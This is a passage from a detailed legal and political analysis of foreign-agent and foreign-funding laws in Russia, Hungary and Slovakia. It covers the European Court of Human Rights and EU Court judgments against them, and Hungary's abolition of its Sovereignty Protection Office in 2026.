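| 2020 | Any individual or unregistered group | Any foreign money, plus political activity |
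| 2022 | Anyone | Foreign support or influence, plus political activity or publishing |

Individuals on the register had to send the ministry regular reports on their personal income and spending, including money from relatives. They also had to label every public message, including posts on their own social media accounts. In text, the label had to be twice the size of the normal font, and in video it had to last at least 15 seconds. On some platforms the label took up almost the whole length allowed for a post. Another change in 2020 barred news outlets and websites, even those not on the register, from mentioning a foreign agent without stating that person's status.

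There was still no minimum amount of foreign funding, so very small sums were enough for a listing. The ministry listed the election monitor Artem Vazhenkov after he cashed in his airline miles with someone who turned out to be a foreigner. The League of Voters Foundation, an election-monitoring group, received less than €3 from a donor whose nationality it could not check. The authorities fined, listed and dissolved the group.

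Fines also multiplied, because officials treated each unlabelled item as a separate offence. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and its director faced 1,044 cases and fines of almost 949 million roubles, or about €16 million. International Memorial, which documented Soviet political repression, and its chairman received 20 fines totalling 4.5 million roubles for unlabelled items that included a database of victims and a board game about Soviet history. In December 2021 Russian courts ordered International Memorial and its sister organisation, the Memorial Human Rights Centre, to be dissolved on the grounds that they had concealed their status, although both had been on a public government register for years.

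### The first Strasbourg judgment and the comparison with FARA

Ecodefence had complained to the European Court of Human Rights in February 2013, well before the ministry listed it. The court combined its case with those of other groups, 73 NGOs in all, and ruled on 14 June 2022. The International Bar Association's *European Court of Human Rights rules ‘too late’ on foreign agents law* reflects how many lawyers felt about the nine-year wait. By then, several of the applicants no longer existed. The court had told Russia to suspend the dissolution of International Memorial until it decided the case, but Russia had gone ahead with it.

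The government's main defence was that other democracies, above all the United States, did the same. It argued that an "agent" is simply someone who carries out tasks for another, and that FARA's definition was essentially similar to Russia's. The European Court of Human Rights did not accept this. FARA requires some link between what the agent does and what a foreign principal wants, while the Russian law presumed that link from foreign funding. A group could not rebut the presumption, even by proving that it chose its own projects and had never taken an instruction from a donor. The Court found that nobody had even alleged that any of the 73 NGOs had acted on a foreigner's orders or in a foreigner's interests.

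A group of Hungarian NGOs told the court that FARA is aimed at professional lobbyists and not at civil society, but it had been used to prosecute Du Bois and the Peace Information Center. The court's 2024 judgment said that FARA requires substantive evidence of "control or direction", although American judges had held in 1982 that a specific request can be enough. Requiring a link to a foreign principal still matters in practice. The case against the Peace Information Center collapsed because prosecutors could not connect it to the committee in Paris. Under Russia's 2012 law, they could have looked for a single foreign donation instead.

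The court also found the law too vague for anyone to know how to obey it. It accepted that "political" can never be defined exactly, but said this made it more important for officials to apply the term consistently, which they had not done. They had treated cleaning riverbanks, teaching doctors about HIV prevention and signing a letter of solidarity with Ukrainian environmentalists as political activity. The term "foreign funding" was just as unclear. When a hotel in Oslo refunded a group that had overpaid for conference rooms, Russian judges counted the refund as foreign financing. Golos turned down prize money from Norway, and a court at first accepted that it had received nothing. On appeal, the same court decided that Golos had disposed of the money as an owner would by refusing it, and so must have received it. That decision was reviewed only after Russia's ombudsman intervened.

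The government claimed that "foreign agent" had no negative meaning and that any such association was a leftover Soviet stereotype. The applicants pointed out that member states' lawyers at Strasbourg normally have the title of Agent, and that Russia had objected to using it for its own. They also cited a large 2016 survey in which 60% of Russians had negative associations with the term and 3% had positive ones. The government offered no evidence of its own and did not explain why it had chosen those words. Because of the label, regional education officials told schools and colleges to restrict staff and student participation in one listed group's events, and border guards stopped working with Sakhalin Environment Watch against poachers.

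The judges considered whether domestic money could replace foreign grants. The government said that state support for NGOs had risen from 1 billion roubles in 2011 to 7 billion in 2017, and that two of the applicants in the case had won presidential grants in 2018. Those two grants are evidence that the state did not cut off every listed group. But other applicants had sought grants without success, and the government did not explain how it chose the winners. Independent researchers found that the largest recipients between 2013 and 2015 included the Russian Orthodox Church, pro-Kremlin youth groups, and a bikers' club that Putin supported.

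The court accepted transparency as a legitimate aim for laws on foreign funding and said that foreign involvement in elections, or in the funding of political movements, may justify stricter rules. Russia lost because its law reached far beyond those areas and added little to what the 2006 reports already disclosed. Even the lowest fines, for what were essentially paperwork offences, equalled one to three years of subsistence income. The court found a violation of freedom of association and awarded Ecodefence €14,420 in damages and costs.

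### "Foreign influence": the law of July 2022

A month after the judgment, Russia replaced all its earlier foreign-agent laws with Law 255-FZ, which dropped the requirement of foreign money. A person or organisation now qualifies by receiving foreign "support" or by being "under foreign influence in other forms". Support includes help with organisation, methods or science, and influence includes "coercion, persuasion and other methods". Political activity is no longer required either, because publishing any information for the general public is enough.

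Under this definition, the health charity could return its grant and still qualify as a foreign agent, for instance if a Danish epidemiologist helped design a survey that the charity published. The law also treats anyone under a foreigner's influence as a foreign source. So if the epidemiologist persuades the charity's director of something, and the director persuades a local journalist, the journalist may be under foreign influence too. The definition sets no limit on the length of such a chain. Almost everyone who writes in public has been persuaded of something by a foreigner, so the ministry can choose which of them to label.

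The law also barred foreign agents from much of public life. They may not hold public office, work in the civil service, sit on official advisory boards, organise public events or donate to campaigns. They may not teach children or work in state schools and universities, and shops must sell their books in opaque packaging marked "18+". They cannot receive state grants, including for the arts, or take part in environmental impact assessments, the kind of work Ecodefence had campaigned on.

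Later amendments targeted foreign agents' income. Since March 2024 Russian businesses have been banned from advertising in foreign agents' media, which cut off a main source of revenue for popular YouTube interviewers such as Yury Dud. Since March 2025 anyone who owes a foreign agent royalties or rent has had to pay the money into a special rouble account, which the agent cannot draw on freely while on the register. Repeated breaches of the rules within a year could already lead to two years in prison, and in October 2025 parliament lowered the threshold for a criminal case to one earlier penalty.

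### The second judgment

In October 2024 the European Court of Human Rights decided *Kobaliya*, which combined 107 applications from NGOs, media organisations and individuals. The court concluded that the amendments made from 2017 onwards, including the 2022 law, had moved Russia's rules further from the European Convention instead of correcting the faults of the original law. The authorities had not produced evidence in any of the cases that an applicant was under foreign control. The judges said that forcing people to describe themselves in terms they thought false violated their right to remain silent as well as their right to speak. They also found violations of the right to private life, because the ministry had published people's dates of birth and tax numbers and had made them account for small items of personal spending.

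The judges compared the label to how past authoritarian regimes singled out groups for discrimination, and wrote that the legislation "bears the hallmarks of a totalitarian regime". The court's summary, *Judgment concerning the Russian Federation* (2024), described the law's purpose as punishment and intimidation. Krupskiy's commentary *Kobaliya and others v. Russia* (2025) treats the later legislation as harsher than the version in the first case.

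The applicants had new survey evidence from a 2023 poll by the All-Russian Centre for the Study of Public Opinion, a state-owned pollster. In the poll, 61% of respondents defined foreign agents as traitors who spread lies about Russia for money from unfriendly states, while only 16% saw them as defenders of citizens' rights whom the authorities wanted to intimidate. If a media outlet that interested them received the label, 24% said they would stop using it and 14% would use it less, but 46% said it would make no difference. But respondents in wartime Russia may not tell a state pollster that they sympathise with the government's critics, and the question about media was hypothetical, like the one in Keene's Gallup poll. Even so, the poll makes it difficult to argue that the Russian public reads "foreign agent" as a neutral statement about funding.

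*Kobaliya* is less thorough on the 2022 law than its language suggests. The Russian government had stopped sending submissions, so nobody defended the new law before the court. The judges therefore declined to decide whether the law's wording was clear enough, and considered only whether its restrictions were necessary in a democratic society. They found a violation on that ground. The definition of influence would probably have failed the clarity test too, but courts in other countries have no detailed ruling on it to follow.

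Neither judgment changed anything in Russia. The Council of Europe expelled the country in March 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 11 June, three days before the first ruling, Putin signed legislation under which Russia would not carry out Strasbourg judgments that took effect after 15 March. Russia remained a party to the Convention until 16 September 2022. The court can still rule on what happened before that date, and it has applied *Kobaliya* to later foreign-agent cases, but someone the ministry first lists today cannot complain to it. Its judgments create a record and a legal right to compensation, but the other member states have no practical means of making Russia pay.

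### The register in 2026

On 20 November 2026 the register listed 1,304 people and organisations, including 179 added since January, according to *Штрафы иноагентов выросли* (2026), a report on foreign agents' fines by the Russian news agency APN. The total may include the 263 that the ministry has removed. Between January and September the media regulator brought 189 cases against foreign agents, 7.4% more than a year earlier. Courts imposed fines of 14.8 million roubles, up 72%. The most common offences were missing labels and "propaganda" about LGBT people or gender transition.

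Parliament has kept tightening the law. Under an act that Putin signed in June 2026, the ministry can demand a foreign agent's bank records electronically and must receive them within three days. Foreign agents also lost the right to commission or carry public-service advertising. The bank rule also covers people the ministry might list in future, according to *Путин ужесточил контроль за иностранными агентами* (2026) in the government's official newspaper, *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. In the same article, Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the lower house, said the measures would protect Russia from people who had betrayed their country. The Russian government had earlier told Strasbourg that the term "foreign agent" did not imply betrayal. Under another provision, foreign agents whose request for removal fails must wait a year before trying again, according to Kashevarova's report on state television's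 news site, *Госдума приняла закон об усиленном контроле за иноагентами*.

In July both houses of parliament approved measures against people abroad who evade criminal or administrative penalties, with foreign agents among the main targets. The measures would let the authorities freeze these people's bank accounts and refuse them online state services, Petrova (2026) reported in *Совфед одобрил законы об ограничениях для иноагентов и скрывающихся за рубежом преступников*. Online services matter greatly to exiles, who cannot safely visit a Russian government office.

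Recent additions to the register have little in common except the state's disapproval. In October the ministry added a limited company and an association of German cultural groups, according to its *О реестре иностранных агентов* (2026). Meduza's *Russia adds two unregistered antiwar opposition parties to its 'foreign agents' list* (2026) reports that in November the ministry added two antiwar parties that it had never registered as parties, the poet Galina Rymbu, and several activists and journalists.

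In its notice of 4 December, the Justice Ministry said it had listed N. S. Budaeva because she had spread false information about government decisions and the electoral system, opposed the war in Ukraine, helped to produce and distribute foreign agents' material, and dealt with "undesirable" organisations. The term "undesirable" comes from a separate 2015 law against foreign organisations. The Strasbourg court has also condemned that law, as The Kyiv Independent's *European human rights court rules against Russian undesirable organizations law* reported. The ministry added that Budaeva lives abroad, but it did not mention any foreign money.

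## Hungary, 2017–2021: the transparency law and the EU Court's judgment

In August 2013 *Heti Válasz*, a pro-government Hungarian weekly, listed 11 NGOs that had received grants from George Soros's Open Society Foundations and similar donors. It accused Soros, a Budapest-born American financier, of paying for a "civil" opposition. Within days a spokesman for Fidesz, the governing party, said these groups received millions of dollars and all they had to do in return was attack the government. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group he had named, sued him. In July 2014 a court ordered him and the party to apologise, noting that they had not even tried to offer evidence. They appealed, according to the Committee's *Timeline of Governmental Attacks Against Hungarian Civil Society Organisations* (2017).

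The government next targeted an NGO fund financed by Norway and its partners. The Hungarian foundation Ökotárs ran the fund after winning an open tender, beating bidders that included Századvég, a research institute funded mostly by government contracts. In spring 2014 the prime minister's office claimed that Ökotárs had close ties to an opposition party and ordered a state audit, although the fund contained no Hungarian public money. Amnesty International (2015) counted 59 NGOs under audit. In a July speech, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán described NGOs as "paid political activists who are trying to help foreign interests" (Hungarian Helsinki Committee, *Timeline of gov attacks against HU NGOs*, 2014). Police raided Ökotárs on 8 September, and a judge later found the raid unlawful. By early 2016 all official proceedings had ended without criminal charges.

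Speeches against the groups continued in January 2017. Szilárd Németh, a deputy leader of Fidesz, told a press conference that the "false NGOs" of the "Soros empire" should be "cleared away from here", Daily News Hungary reported. He thought Donald Trump's election offered an international opportunity to remove them. The German broadcaster DW reported that the party singled out the Helsinki Committee, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Transparency International, and that Soros's foundations funded more than 60 Hungarian NGOs at the time. Fidesz members introduced their bill on foreign-funded organisations in April.

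The Venice Commission thought that some of the bill's transparency rules might meet European standards on paper, but it objected to the context, above all to "a virulent campaign by some state authorities" against groups with foreign funding. This passage appears in *Constitutional Experts’ Report Underlines Threat*, a statement by the Open Society Foundations, the campaign's main target. The Hungarian government replied in *Concerning the preliminary opinion on the draft law on transparency of organisations* that Europe had no settled legal tradition on the subject and that the Commission itself accepted the need for such a law. Parliament delayed the vote, made some changes and passed the bill in June 2017 by 130 votes to 44, with 24 abstentions.

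Whether judges assess the Hungarian law by its text or by its sponsors' speeches makes little difference, because the text contains a milder form of the same accusation. According to the preamble to the Hungarian National Assembly's *Act LXXVI of 2017* (2017), foreign interest groups may use money from "unknown foreign sources" to promote their own interests through Hungarian organisations, and this may threaten the country's political and economic interests. The Act's duties applied equally when the donor was publicly known.

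### What the Act required

The Act covered associations and foundations that received money or other assets from abroad, directly or indirectly, above a yearly threshold. It set the threshold at twice an amount specified in Hungary's money-laundering law. The Hungarian government's *Law on transparency of organisations funded from abroad passed* gives the doubled sum as 7.2 million forints, about €23,500 at the time. The EU Court's judgment gives 7.2 million as the amount before doubling, which would make the threshold 14.4 million, but this looks like a slip.

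The law exempted sports associations, organisations that carry out religious activities, groups representing national minorities, and associations and foundations that Hungarian law does not class as NGOs. European Union grants counted towards the threshold if a group received them directly from the EU, but not if they came through a Hungarian state body. This distinction favoured groups on good terms with the government, because critical groups tended to apply directly to the European Commission.

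Suppose the health charity is Hungarian and has an income of 28 million forints a year, of which 7 million comes from a foundation in Vienna. It is under the threshold, so it has no duties under the Act. In March 2018 the foundation gives another 200,000 forints, about €650, to pay for a conference. This brings the charity's foreign funding to the threshold of 7.2 million, and it must notify the regional court within 15 days. The court enters it in the register as an "organisation receiving support from abroad", and a ministry publishes its name on a government website. The charity must state its new status on its website and in its press products and other publications.

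With its annual report, the charity must also send the court details of its foreign donors. It names each donor who gave at least 500,000 forints (about €1,600) in the year and lists every payment they made. For private individuals, it also gives their country and city. For smaller donors, it reports only how many there were and how much they gave in total. The charity can drop the label only after a full year below the threshold, so because of the extra €650, it must carry the label on its publications until at least the end of 2019.

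The Act took no account of a group's size or work. A hospital foundation with an income of 5 billion forints would have had to register after receiving the same 7.2 million from abroad, or 0.14% of that income, even if it never commented on public affairs.

If a group failed to register, the public prosecutor would send it a notice giving it 30 days to comply, and then a second giving it 15. After that the prosecutor had to ask the court for a fine of between 10,000 and 900,000 forints. The maximum fine was an eighth of the foreign income that brought a group under the law. If the group still refused, the prosecutor could use the general laws on associations, under which a court may appoint an administrator for up to 90 days or, as a last resort, dissolve the organisation. The Act required prosecutors to act proportionately, but it did not specify how long a group could refuse to register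 before dissolution became proportionate.

### Why a donation counts as capital

The European Commission objected within weeks, sending Hungary a formal letter in July 2017. In February 2018 it took the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, with Sweden's support. In January 2020 the court's Advocate General, who gives a legal opinion before the judges decide, concluded that the law broke EU rules on the free movement of capital and on fundamental rights, as Agence Europe's *Hungarian regulations on financing of civil organisations from abroad infringe free movement* reported. The judges agreed on 18 June 2020 in *Commission v Hungary* (2020).

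The Court started with the free movement of capital, which the EU treaties protect. The treaties do not define "capital movements", but the Court had already held that the term includes gifts and inheritances as well as loans.

A national rule restricts movements of capital if it is liable to deter people from making them. The judges found three reasons why the Hungarian law would deter them. The register and the label singled out groups with foreign money and created "a climate of distrust" around them. Only these groups had to do the paperwork. Donors abroad could also expect their names and gifts to be made public.

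Hungary objected that the Commission had produced no evidence that the law had had any practical effect. The court replied that when nobody disputes that a law exists and applies, the Commission can prove its case by analysing the text. This is normal in EU law, but it means that the judgment is good authority on what a state may not do to foreign donors and contains no finding that donations fell. Amnesty International's *Hungary* (2021) reports that Hungarian groups said they had lost no international institutional donors because of the law, though some smaller organisations had become hesitant about taking foreign money.

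### Why the law discriminated

Hungary argued that the law treated everyone alike because it depended on where the money came from, not on the donor's nationality. It also said that foreign and domestic donations were not comparable, since Hungarian officials could monitor domestic donors more easily and other countries might have weaker rules on money laundering.

The court rejected both arguments. The law treated donors living in Hungary differently from those living elsewhere, and under EU law a distinction by residence is usually indirect discrimination by nationality, because most people who live abroad are foreigners. Residence and nationality do not always match, since a Hungarian nurse working in Vienna would have counted as a foreign source and a German pensioner in Budapest would not. But the court held that residence cannot by definition be the objective difference that justifies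 unequal treatment, since a state could then justify any restriction based on residence by citing residence itself.

Even a discriminatory restriction can be lawful if it is proportionate, which Hungary had to prove from the facts of the case.

### Hungary's defence of transparency

Hungary's main defence was that the public should know who finances organisations that influence public life. It pointed out that foreign funding of Hungarian civil society had risen from 68.4 billion forints (about €228 million) in 2010 to 169.6 billion forints (about €565 million) in 2015.

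The court accepted the law's aim, as the Commission and Sweden had, because some civil society organisations have significant influence on public debate. It also accepted that a state may apply stricter rules to money from outside the EU, because non-member countries do not share the EU's common rules and cooperation between authorities.

The defence failed because the law did not match its aim. Its duties covered every group above the threshold, although Hungary could have targeted only those "genuinely likely to have a significant influence on public life and public debate". They also applied equally to money from any country, even though Hungary had more freedom to regulate money from outside the EU. Hungary did not explain either choice.

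The judges inferred from the preamble and the label that Hungary wanted transparency because it regarded foreign support as a danger to its interests. They were willing to suppose that some foreign donations were dangerous, but held that a state could not presume that all foreign money, and every organisation that accepted it, was "intrinsically liable" to endanger the country. The European Court of Human Rights objected to a similar presumption in Russia's law two years later.

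The court's reasoning still allows many kinds of disclosure law. A law requiring all large campaigning organisations to publish their main sources of income, domestic or foreign, would avoid the faults the court identified. However, the court did not say how to measure influence, and the Hungarian government soon took advantage of this omission.

### The defence of public order and security

As a fallback, Hungary argued that the law helped to fight money laundering, terrorist financing and organised crime. The court agreed that states may restrict the movement of capital for these purposes, since EU legislation on them is incomplete. But it held that there must be a genuine and serious threat, and that Hungary's figures on the growth of foreign funding did not show one.

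The court added that even if a potential threat were enough to justify a state response, the response would have to match the threat's seriousness, and a threshold of 7.2 million forints (€23,500) a year was clearly too low to correspond to a serious threat to society. This argument is sound for political influence, because an organisation can hardly endanger a country's institutions with so little money. It is weaker for terrorism, which can cost very little. But a law against terrorist financing would have no reason to exempt sports clubs and religious organisations, or to make anyone print a label.

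### Association, privacy and personal data

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds member states only when they are implementing EU law, and states mostly decide for themselves how to regulate charities. The court could apply the Charter to Hungary's law because the law restricted the free movement of capital, which the EU treaties protect. A state that tries to justify restricting a treaty freedom is acting within EU law and must respect the Charter. European Law Blog's *Protecting civil society organisations in the Member States* (2020) calls such cases "integrated Charter infringements", because the same law breaks both market rules and fundamental rights. This argument depends on money crossing a border, so a Hungarian law that harassed groups regardless of where their money came from would have been much harder to challenge this way.

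The court held that a law interferes with freedom of association if it makes fundraising much harder, gives a group a bad image through compulsory publicity, or threatens it with dissolution. Hungary said that its label was neutral and that the law's preamble attached no blame to foreign money. But it accepted that the label had to be read in light of the preamble, which described foreign support as a possible threat. The court concluded that the label stigmatised the groups that carried it.

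The right to private life protected individual donors but not a foundation or company, unless its official name included a person's name. So the Viennese foundation could not have complained about its privacy, but a retired doctor in Vienna who gave the charity 600,000 forints could have. The court found that the law also limited the right to data protection. Hungary had argued that the information was not personal data, and never tried to show that the state would process it fairly, as the Charter requires.

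These limits on rights might still have been lawful with a good enough justification. Because the court had already rejected transparency and security as justifications for restricting the movement of capital, it briefly concluded that they could not justify limiting rights either. It therefore did not decide how much information about an individual donor a better-designed law could make public.

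### Registration and refusal

By the end of 2017, about 80 organisations had registered, including leading charities, animal welfare groups and environmental organisations. About ten others, mostly human rights and community development groups, publicly refused. In August 2017, 23 NGOs asked Hungary's Constitutional Court to strike the law down. The Constitutional Court paused the case to await the EU Court's ruling, and had still not decided it nine months after that ruling. The register kept growing after the EU Court ruled against the law, from 162 groups in November 2020 to 177 the following March.

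Amnesty International reported that by spring 2021 prosecutors had not inspected or penalised any organisation under the law, including those that refused to comply, although another passage in its report refers to unspecified consequences for a few groups. Amnesty interviewed 15 people and groups, mostly critical watchdogs, and was itself one of the 23 complainants, but the law's opponents would have had no reason to hide a fine. One NGO director thought the government did not want to shut critics down, because it would lose a useful enemy and provoke an international scandal. Prosecutors may also have held back because of the case in Luxembourg.

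The interviewees still blamed the law for a chilling effect. Companies and private donors in Hungary gave anonymously or avoided involvement. Schools and kindergartens ended joint projects with "foreign-funded" groups because they feared political consequences. In Pécs, a southern city, the municipal assembly passed a resolution asking residents not to provide space to or cooperate with the Power of Humanity Foundation, which was running a Soros-funded project. The foundation lost its office and later won a court ruling that the resolution had damaged its reputation.

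The law's effects are hard to separate from those of the campaign around it. The animal shelters and humanitarian charities on the register reported no direct stigma, despite carrying the label. Some groups that refused the label were attacked anyway, including the Helsinki Committee and Amnesty, which the government accused in October 2017 of supporting illegal immigration and terrorism. Whether a group criticized the government seems to have mattered more than whether it was on the register. The law probably did its harm by giving the accusation an official form that a mayor or school principal could cite.

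<br>

Refusing to register did have consequences for one group, Power of Humanity. In August 2020, two months after the EU Court found the law illegal, the state-founded Tempus Public Foundation rejected the group's application for a grant from Erasmus+, the EU's education programme. Tempus agreed that the group was otherwise eligible, but rejected it because it had not declared that it was registered as foreign-funded. Tempus then included this requirement in its next call for applications, but dropped it in early 2021 after the group complained.

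The pressure also led about 30 national NGOs to form a coalition called Civilizáció, which almost 300 organisations eventually endorsed. Rural groups were reluctant to join because many depended on money from local councils. Several foreign foundations began or resumed funding in Hungary. Hungarians can assign 1% of their income tax to a nonprofit, and the total they gave this way rose from 7.5 to 8.28 billion forints in 2018.

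### Audits by size

Hungary did not immediately repeal the law after the judgment. The European Commission wrote to the government twice in autumn 2020, and in February 2021 it sent a formal notice, the first step towards financial penalties. Justice Minister Judit Varga replied in a public debate that non-compliance was "not an issue" and that the government would replace the law with other means of ensuring transparency. Parliament voted on 18 May 2021 to repeal the law from 1 July.

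At the same time it passed Act XLIX of 2021, on civil society organisations "capable of influencing public life". The law requires the State Audit Office to audit associations and foundations with a balance-sheet total of at least 20 million forints (about €55,000), with exceptions for sport, religion and some other fields. NGOs estimated that about 4,000 groups would qualify, according to Civic Space Watch. The law contains no foreign-funding test, label or list of donors.

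The government presented this as compliance with the court's judgment. The Act's explanatory memorandum, which Századvég quotes, cites the judges' remark that certain NGOs can significantly influence public life. But the judges were referring to groups that are influential because of their aims and means, and a balance sheet measures only assets. An animal shelter that owns its building could easily have more than 20 million forints in assets, while a campaign group in a rented office might not. The health charity's audit risk would depend on what it owned, and its Viennese grant would no longer matter.

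The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *LexNGO2021* (2022) also objects that the State Audit Office's constitutional role is to check public money, which many of these groups do not receive. The Office publishes its conclusions about each group, which cannot challenge them in court. Eight organisations took the law to the Constitutional Court in December 2021. In May 2022, weeks after Fidesz won another election, the Audit Office asked dozens of NGOs for their accounting and cash-handling policies. Századvég, the institute that had once bid to run the Norwegian fund, called the checks "totally justified".

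*Hungary's 2021 Anti-NGO Law*, a legal opinion from reclaiming.eu, argues that the audits also violate EU law because they prolong the hostile climate created by the earlier Act and discourage foreign funders. That case would be harder to win. The 2017 law failed largely because its text treated foreign money differently, whereas the audits apply equally to groups with only Hungarian donors. The argument therefore has to rely on the new law's purpose and practical effects, which would require a kind of evidence that the Commission did not need in 2020.

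The government later openly took up the issue of foreign funding again through its Sovereignty Protection Office, which a new parliament voted to abolish in June 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary’s Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026).

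## The European Union, 2021–2026: new laws after the judgment

In December 2023, Hungary passed an Act on the protection of national sovereignty that avoided most of what the EU Court had rejected in 2020. The Act had no register of foreign-funded groups and no label for them. It created the Sovereignty Protection Office to look for people and organisations serving foreign interests and publish what it found.

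### An office that could publish but not punish

The Office targeted activities that might influence democratic processes or the will of voters and were carried out in the interest of other states or "foreign actors". The Act mentioned foreign support as a typical feature of such activities but did not require it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-829/24* (2026), a press release on the later court case. In this respect the Act was closer to Russia's 2022 law on foreign influence than to Hungary's 2017 law.

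The Office could demand any information, including personal data, from the people it investigated and pass it to other authorities. Euronews (2024) reported that Hungary's secret services had to help it. The Office could not fine or dissolve anyone, and courts could not review its investigations. According to the International Press Institute (2026), a press-freedom group, it was headed by a speechwriter for Prime Minister Viktor Orbán.

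The Office opened in February 2024. That June it began investigating the corruption watchdog Transparency International Hungary and the investigative journalism nonprofit Átlátszó. It also drew up a list of news outlets it considered "pro-war". The list included the news site Telex, which described it in *European Commission takes Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Act to European Court of Justice* (2024).

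The Office used the authority of the state to publish opinions about whose interests a group served. A defender of the Act could say that these reports restricted nobody because they had no legal consequences. The US Supreme Court used a similar argument in the Canadian films case, where it held that extra information adds to public debate. But the label in that case stated who had made the film, which is a fact rather than an opinion.

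If the Office investigates the health charity and concludes that its vaccination campaign serves foreign drug companies, the charity owes no fine and can go on taking money from Vienna. But the school that lends it a hall may decide that the connection is too risky, as Hungarian schools did after the 2017 law, and a local donor may give to an animal shelter instead. Unlike a fine, the report cannot be appealed, so the charity can only publish a reply, which fewer people will read.

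### Case C-829/24

The European Commission opened proceedings against Hungary in February 2024 and sued in the EU Court on 4 December. In its application, the Commission objected that the Act drew a "binary distinction" between Hungarian and non-Hungarian interests and let the Office ignore Hungary's membership of the EU (*Case C-829/24*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). A Hungarian environmental group that asked Brussels to enforce EU rules on clean rivers might therefore have appeared to serve foreign interests, although EU law entitles it to complain.

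The Commission's case concerned the people and groups, other than political parties and candidates, whom the Office could investigate. The Commission accepted that states may protect their elections, and it did not challenge rules against foreign money for parties and candidates, even where these carried criminal penalties.

Hungary replied that sovereignty, national identity and national security were matters for Hungary alone, and that the Act had no effect on EU law. Advocate General Juliane Kokott rejected both arguments in her opinion of 12 February 2026. She reasoned that the Act came under EU law, even without any fines, because people had a legal duty to answer the Office's questions and some of them provided services or received money across borders.

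Kokott concluded that the Act restricted the free movement of capital, as the 2017 law had, and indirectly discriminated against foreign service providers. She also thought that it interfered with freedom of expression. Journalists might censor themselves to avoid an investigation and a stigmatising report, and the duty to cooperate could require them to identify their anonymous sources. The same measures made it harder for associations to work and raise money. Because the Office's investigations were not ordinary administrative proceedings, she also found it unclear whether the Office had to respect lawyer-client confidentiality, an issue that had not come up in the earlier case.

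Parts of her opinion also help governments that want such laws. She accepted that a state may legitimately act to prevent lobbying on behalf of foreign states and actors, covert attempts to steer democratic debate in their interest, and disinformation from them. In 2020 the judges had accepted only that the public might need to know who funded influential groups. Kokott also found the Office's powers disproportionate only "in part". She might therefore have accepted an office with narrower powers, clear limits on its use of personal data and a right of appeal.

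An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the judges but usually indicates how they will rule, as Telex noted in *Law establishing Sovereignty Protection Office violates EU law* (2026). The judges began deliberating in February, and by early December there appears to have been neither a judgment nor a withdrawal of the case. The International Press Institute expected the abolition of the Office in June to end the case. Abolition does not do so automatically, because the court judges a state by its conduct at the deadline the Commission set before suing, when Hungary's Act was still in force. But the Commission is free to drop the case. If it does, Kokott's opinion will remain the fullest legal analysis of an office of this kind, though without the force of a ruling.

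### The 2025 bill on the transparency of public life

In March 2025 Orbán promised to break up what he called a shadow army of politicians, judges, journalists and activists paid with foreign money. Two months later a Fidesz member introduced a bill that would have given the Office's opinions legal consequences. The Office could have proposed blacklisting foreign-funded organisations it considered a threat to sovereignty, and the government would have listed them by decree. The bill covered media organisations as well as civil society groups (Kalin 2026, *When civil society repression looks like ordinary administration*).

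A listed group would have needed permission from the anti-money-laundering authority to accept money from abroad, and would have lost the right to receive the 1% income-tax donations. The bill would also have made domestic donations difficult, because donors would have had to declare in writing that their money did not come from abroad. The health charity could no longer have put a collecting box in a pharmacy, because getting a signed declaration from each donor would have been impractical.

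The bill set the fine for accepting forbidden money at 25 times the amount. If the charity had taken the 200,000 forints for its conference without permission, it would have faced a fine of 5 million, more than five times the maximum under the 2017 law. The bill would have cut off both foreign grants and money raised at home, which supporters of funding laws often say can replace those grants.

EU law already restricted permits of this type. In 2000, in a case brought by the Church of Scientology, the EU Court ruled on a French law that required permission for foreign investments that might threaten public policy or security. The judges held that the law was too vague because investors could not tell when they needed permission. Under the Hungarian bill, listed groups would have known that they needed a permit, but the grounds for listing them were just as vague. The bill was also based on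 the presumption that foreign money is dangerous in itself, which the court had rejected in 2020.

Protesters gathered in Budapest on 18 May and outside the Office on 27 May. In early June Fidesz postponed the vote until the autumn. Its parliamentary leader, Máté Kocsis, said the governing parties agreed on the aim but were still discussing the means. This may be true, but it explains little, since Fidesz had the votes to pass the bill and had often passed controversial laws within weeks. The protests, pressure from Brussels and an approaching election that Fidesz might lose all gave it reasons to wait, but Kocsis's explanation does not show which mattered most. The bill had still not become law when Hungarians voted the following April.

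### What the election of April 2026 changed

On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won a landslide and ended Orbán's 16 years in power. The legal journal eucrim reports that the EU would release billions of euros in blocked funds only if Hungary restored the rule of law, so the new government had a financial reason to act as well as a campaign promise.

Fidesz had written the Office into the constitution in 2023, so abolishing it required a two-thirds majority, which Tisza had. On 15 June parliament removed the provision from the constitution, and on 30 June it abolished the Office by 135 votes to 44, with six abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026). Fidesz and its ally voted against, and the far-right party Mi Hazánk abstained. Windisch reported in *Délelőtt megszavazták, éjjel kihirdették* (2026) that the law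 appeared in the official gazette that same night. It took effect in mid-July.

The Justice Ministry took over the Office's assets but not its functions. Népszava's *Döntött a parlament, megszűnik a Szuverenitásvédelmi Hivatal* (2026) reports that the abolition law says the Office performed no real public task and that its true purpose was to put political pressure on citizens, organisations and the press. That statement comes from the Office's political opponents and does not replace a court's finding, though it is a remarkable admission for a state to put into law. *Az Európai Bizottság üdvözli a Szuverenitásvédelmi Hivatal megszüntetését* (Papp, 2026) reports that Michael McGrath, the EU's justice commissioner, had already welcomed the plan to abolish the Office as an important step towards restoring the rule of law.

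The sponsors of the 2025 bill lost their majority, and the Office, which was supposed to propose names for the blacklist, was then abolished. The reports it had already published are harder to undo. Human Rights Watch says the Office had targeted academics as well as journalists and civil society groups, and the International Press Institute asked the new government to consider a parliamentary inquiry into the Office's reports and its president.

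The Office operated for more than two years while the case against it went through the EU's procedures, and Hungarian voters removed it before the judges ruled. EUobserver's *The EU Commission has blinked first*, an opinion article from the time of the referral, had warned that court victories came too late to help. It counted the Act as Hungary's third law against NGOs since 2017 and argued that the chilling effect of the first two had continued after the court in Luxembourg ruled against them.

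### Slovakia's law and the audit that followed

In 2024, Slovakia's governing coalition under Robert Fico proposed a bill much like Hungary's 2017 law. It would have made groups that received more than €5,000 a year from abroad call themselves organisations with foreign support. A later version dropped this category and instead treated some NGOs as lobbyists. The coalition then dropped that too, and in April 2025 parliament passed a law that imposed new reporting and disclosure duties on NGOs.

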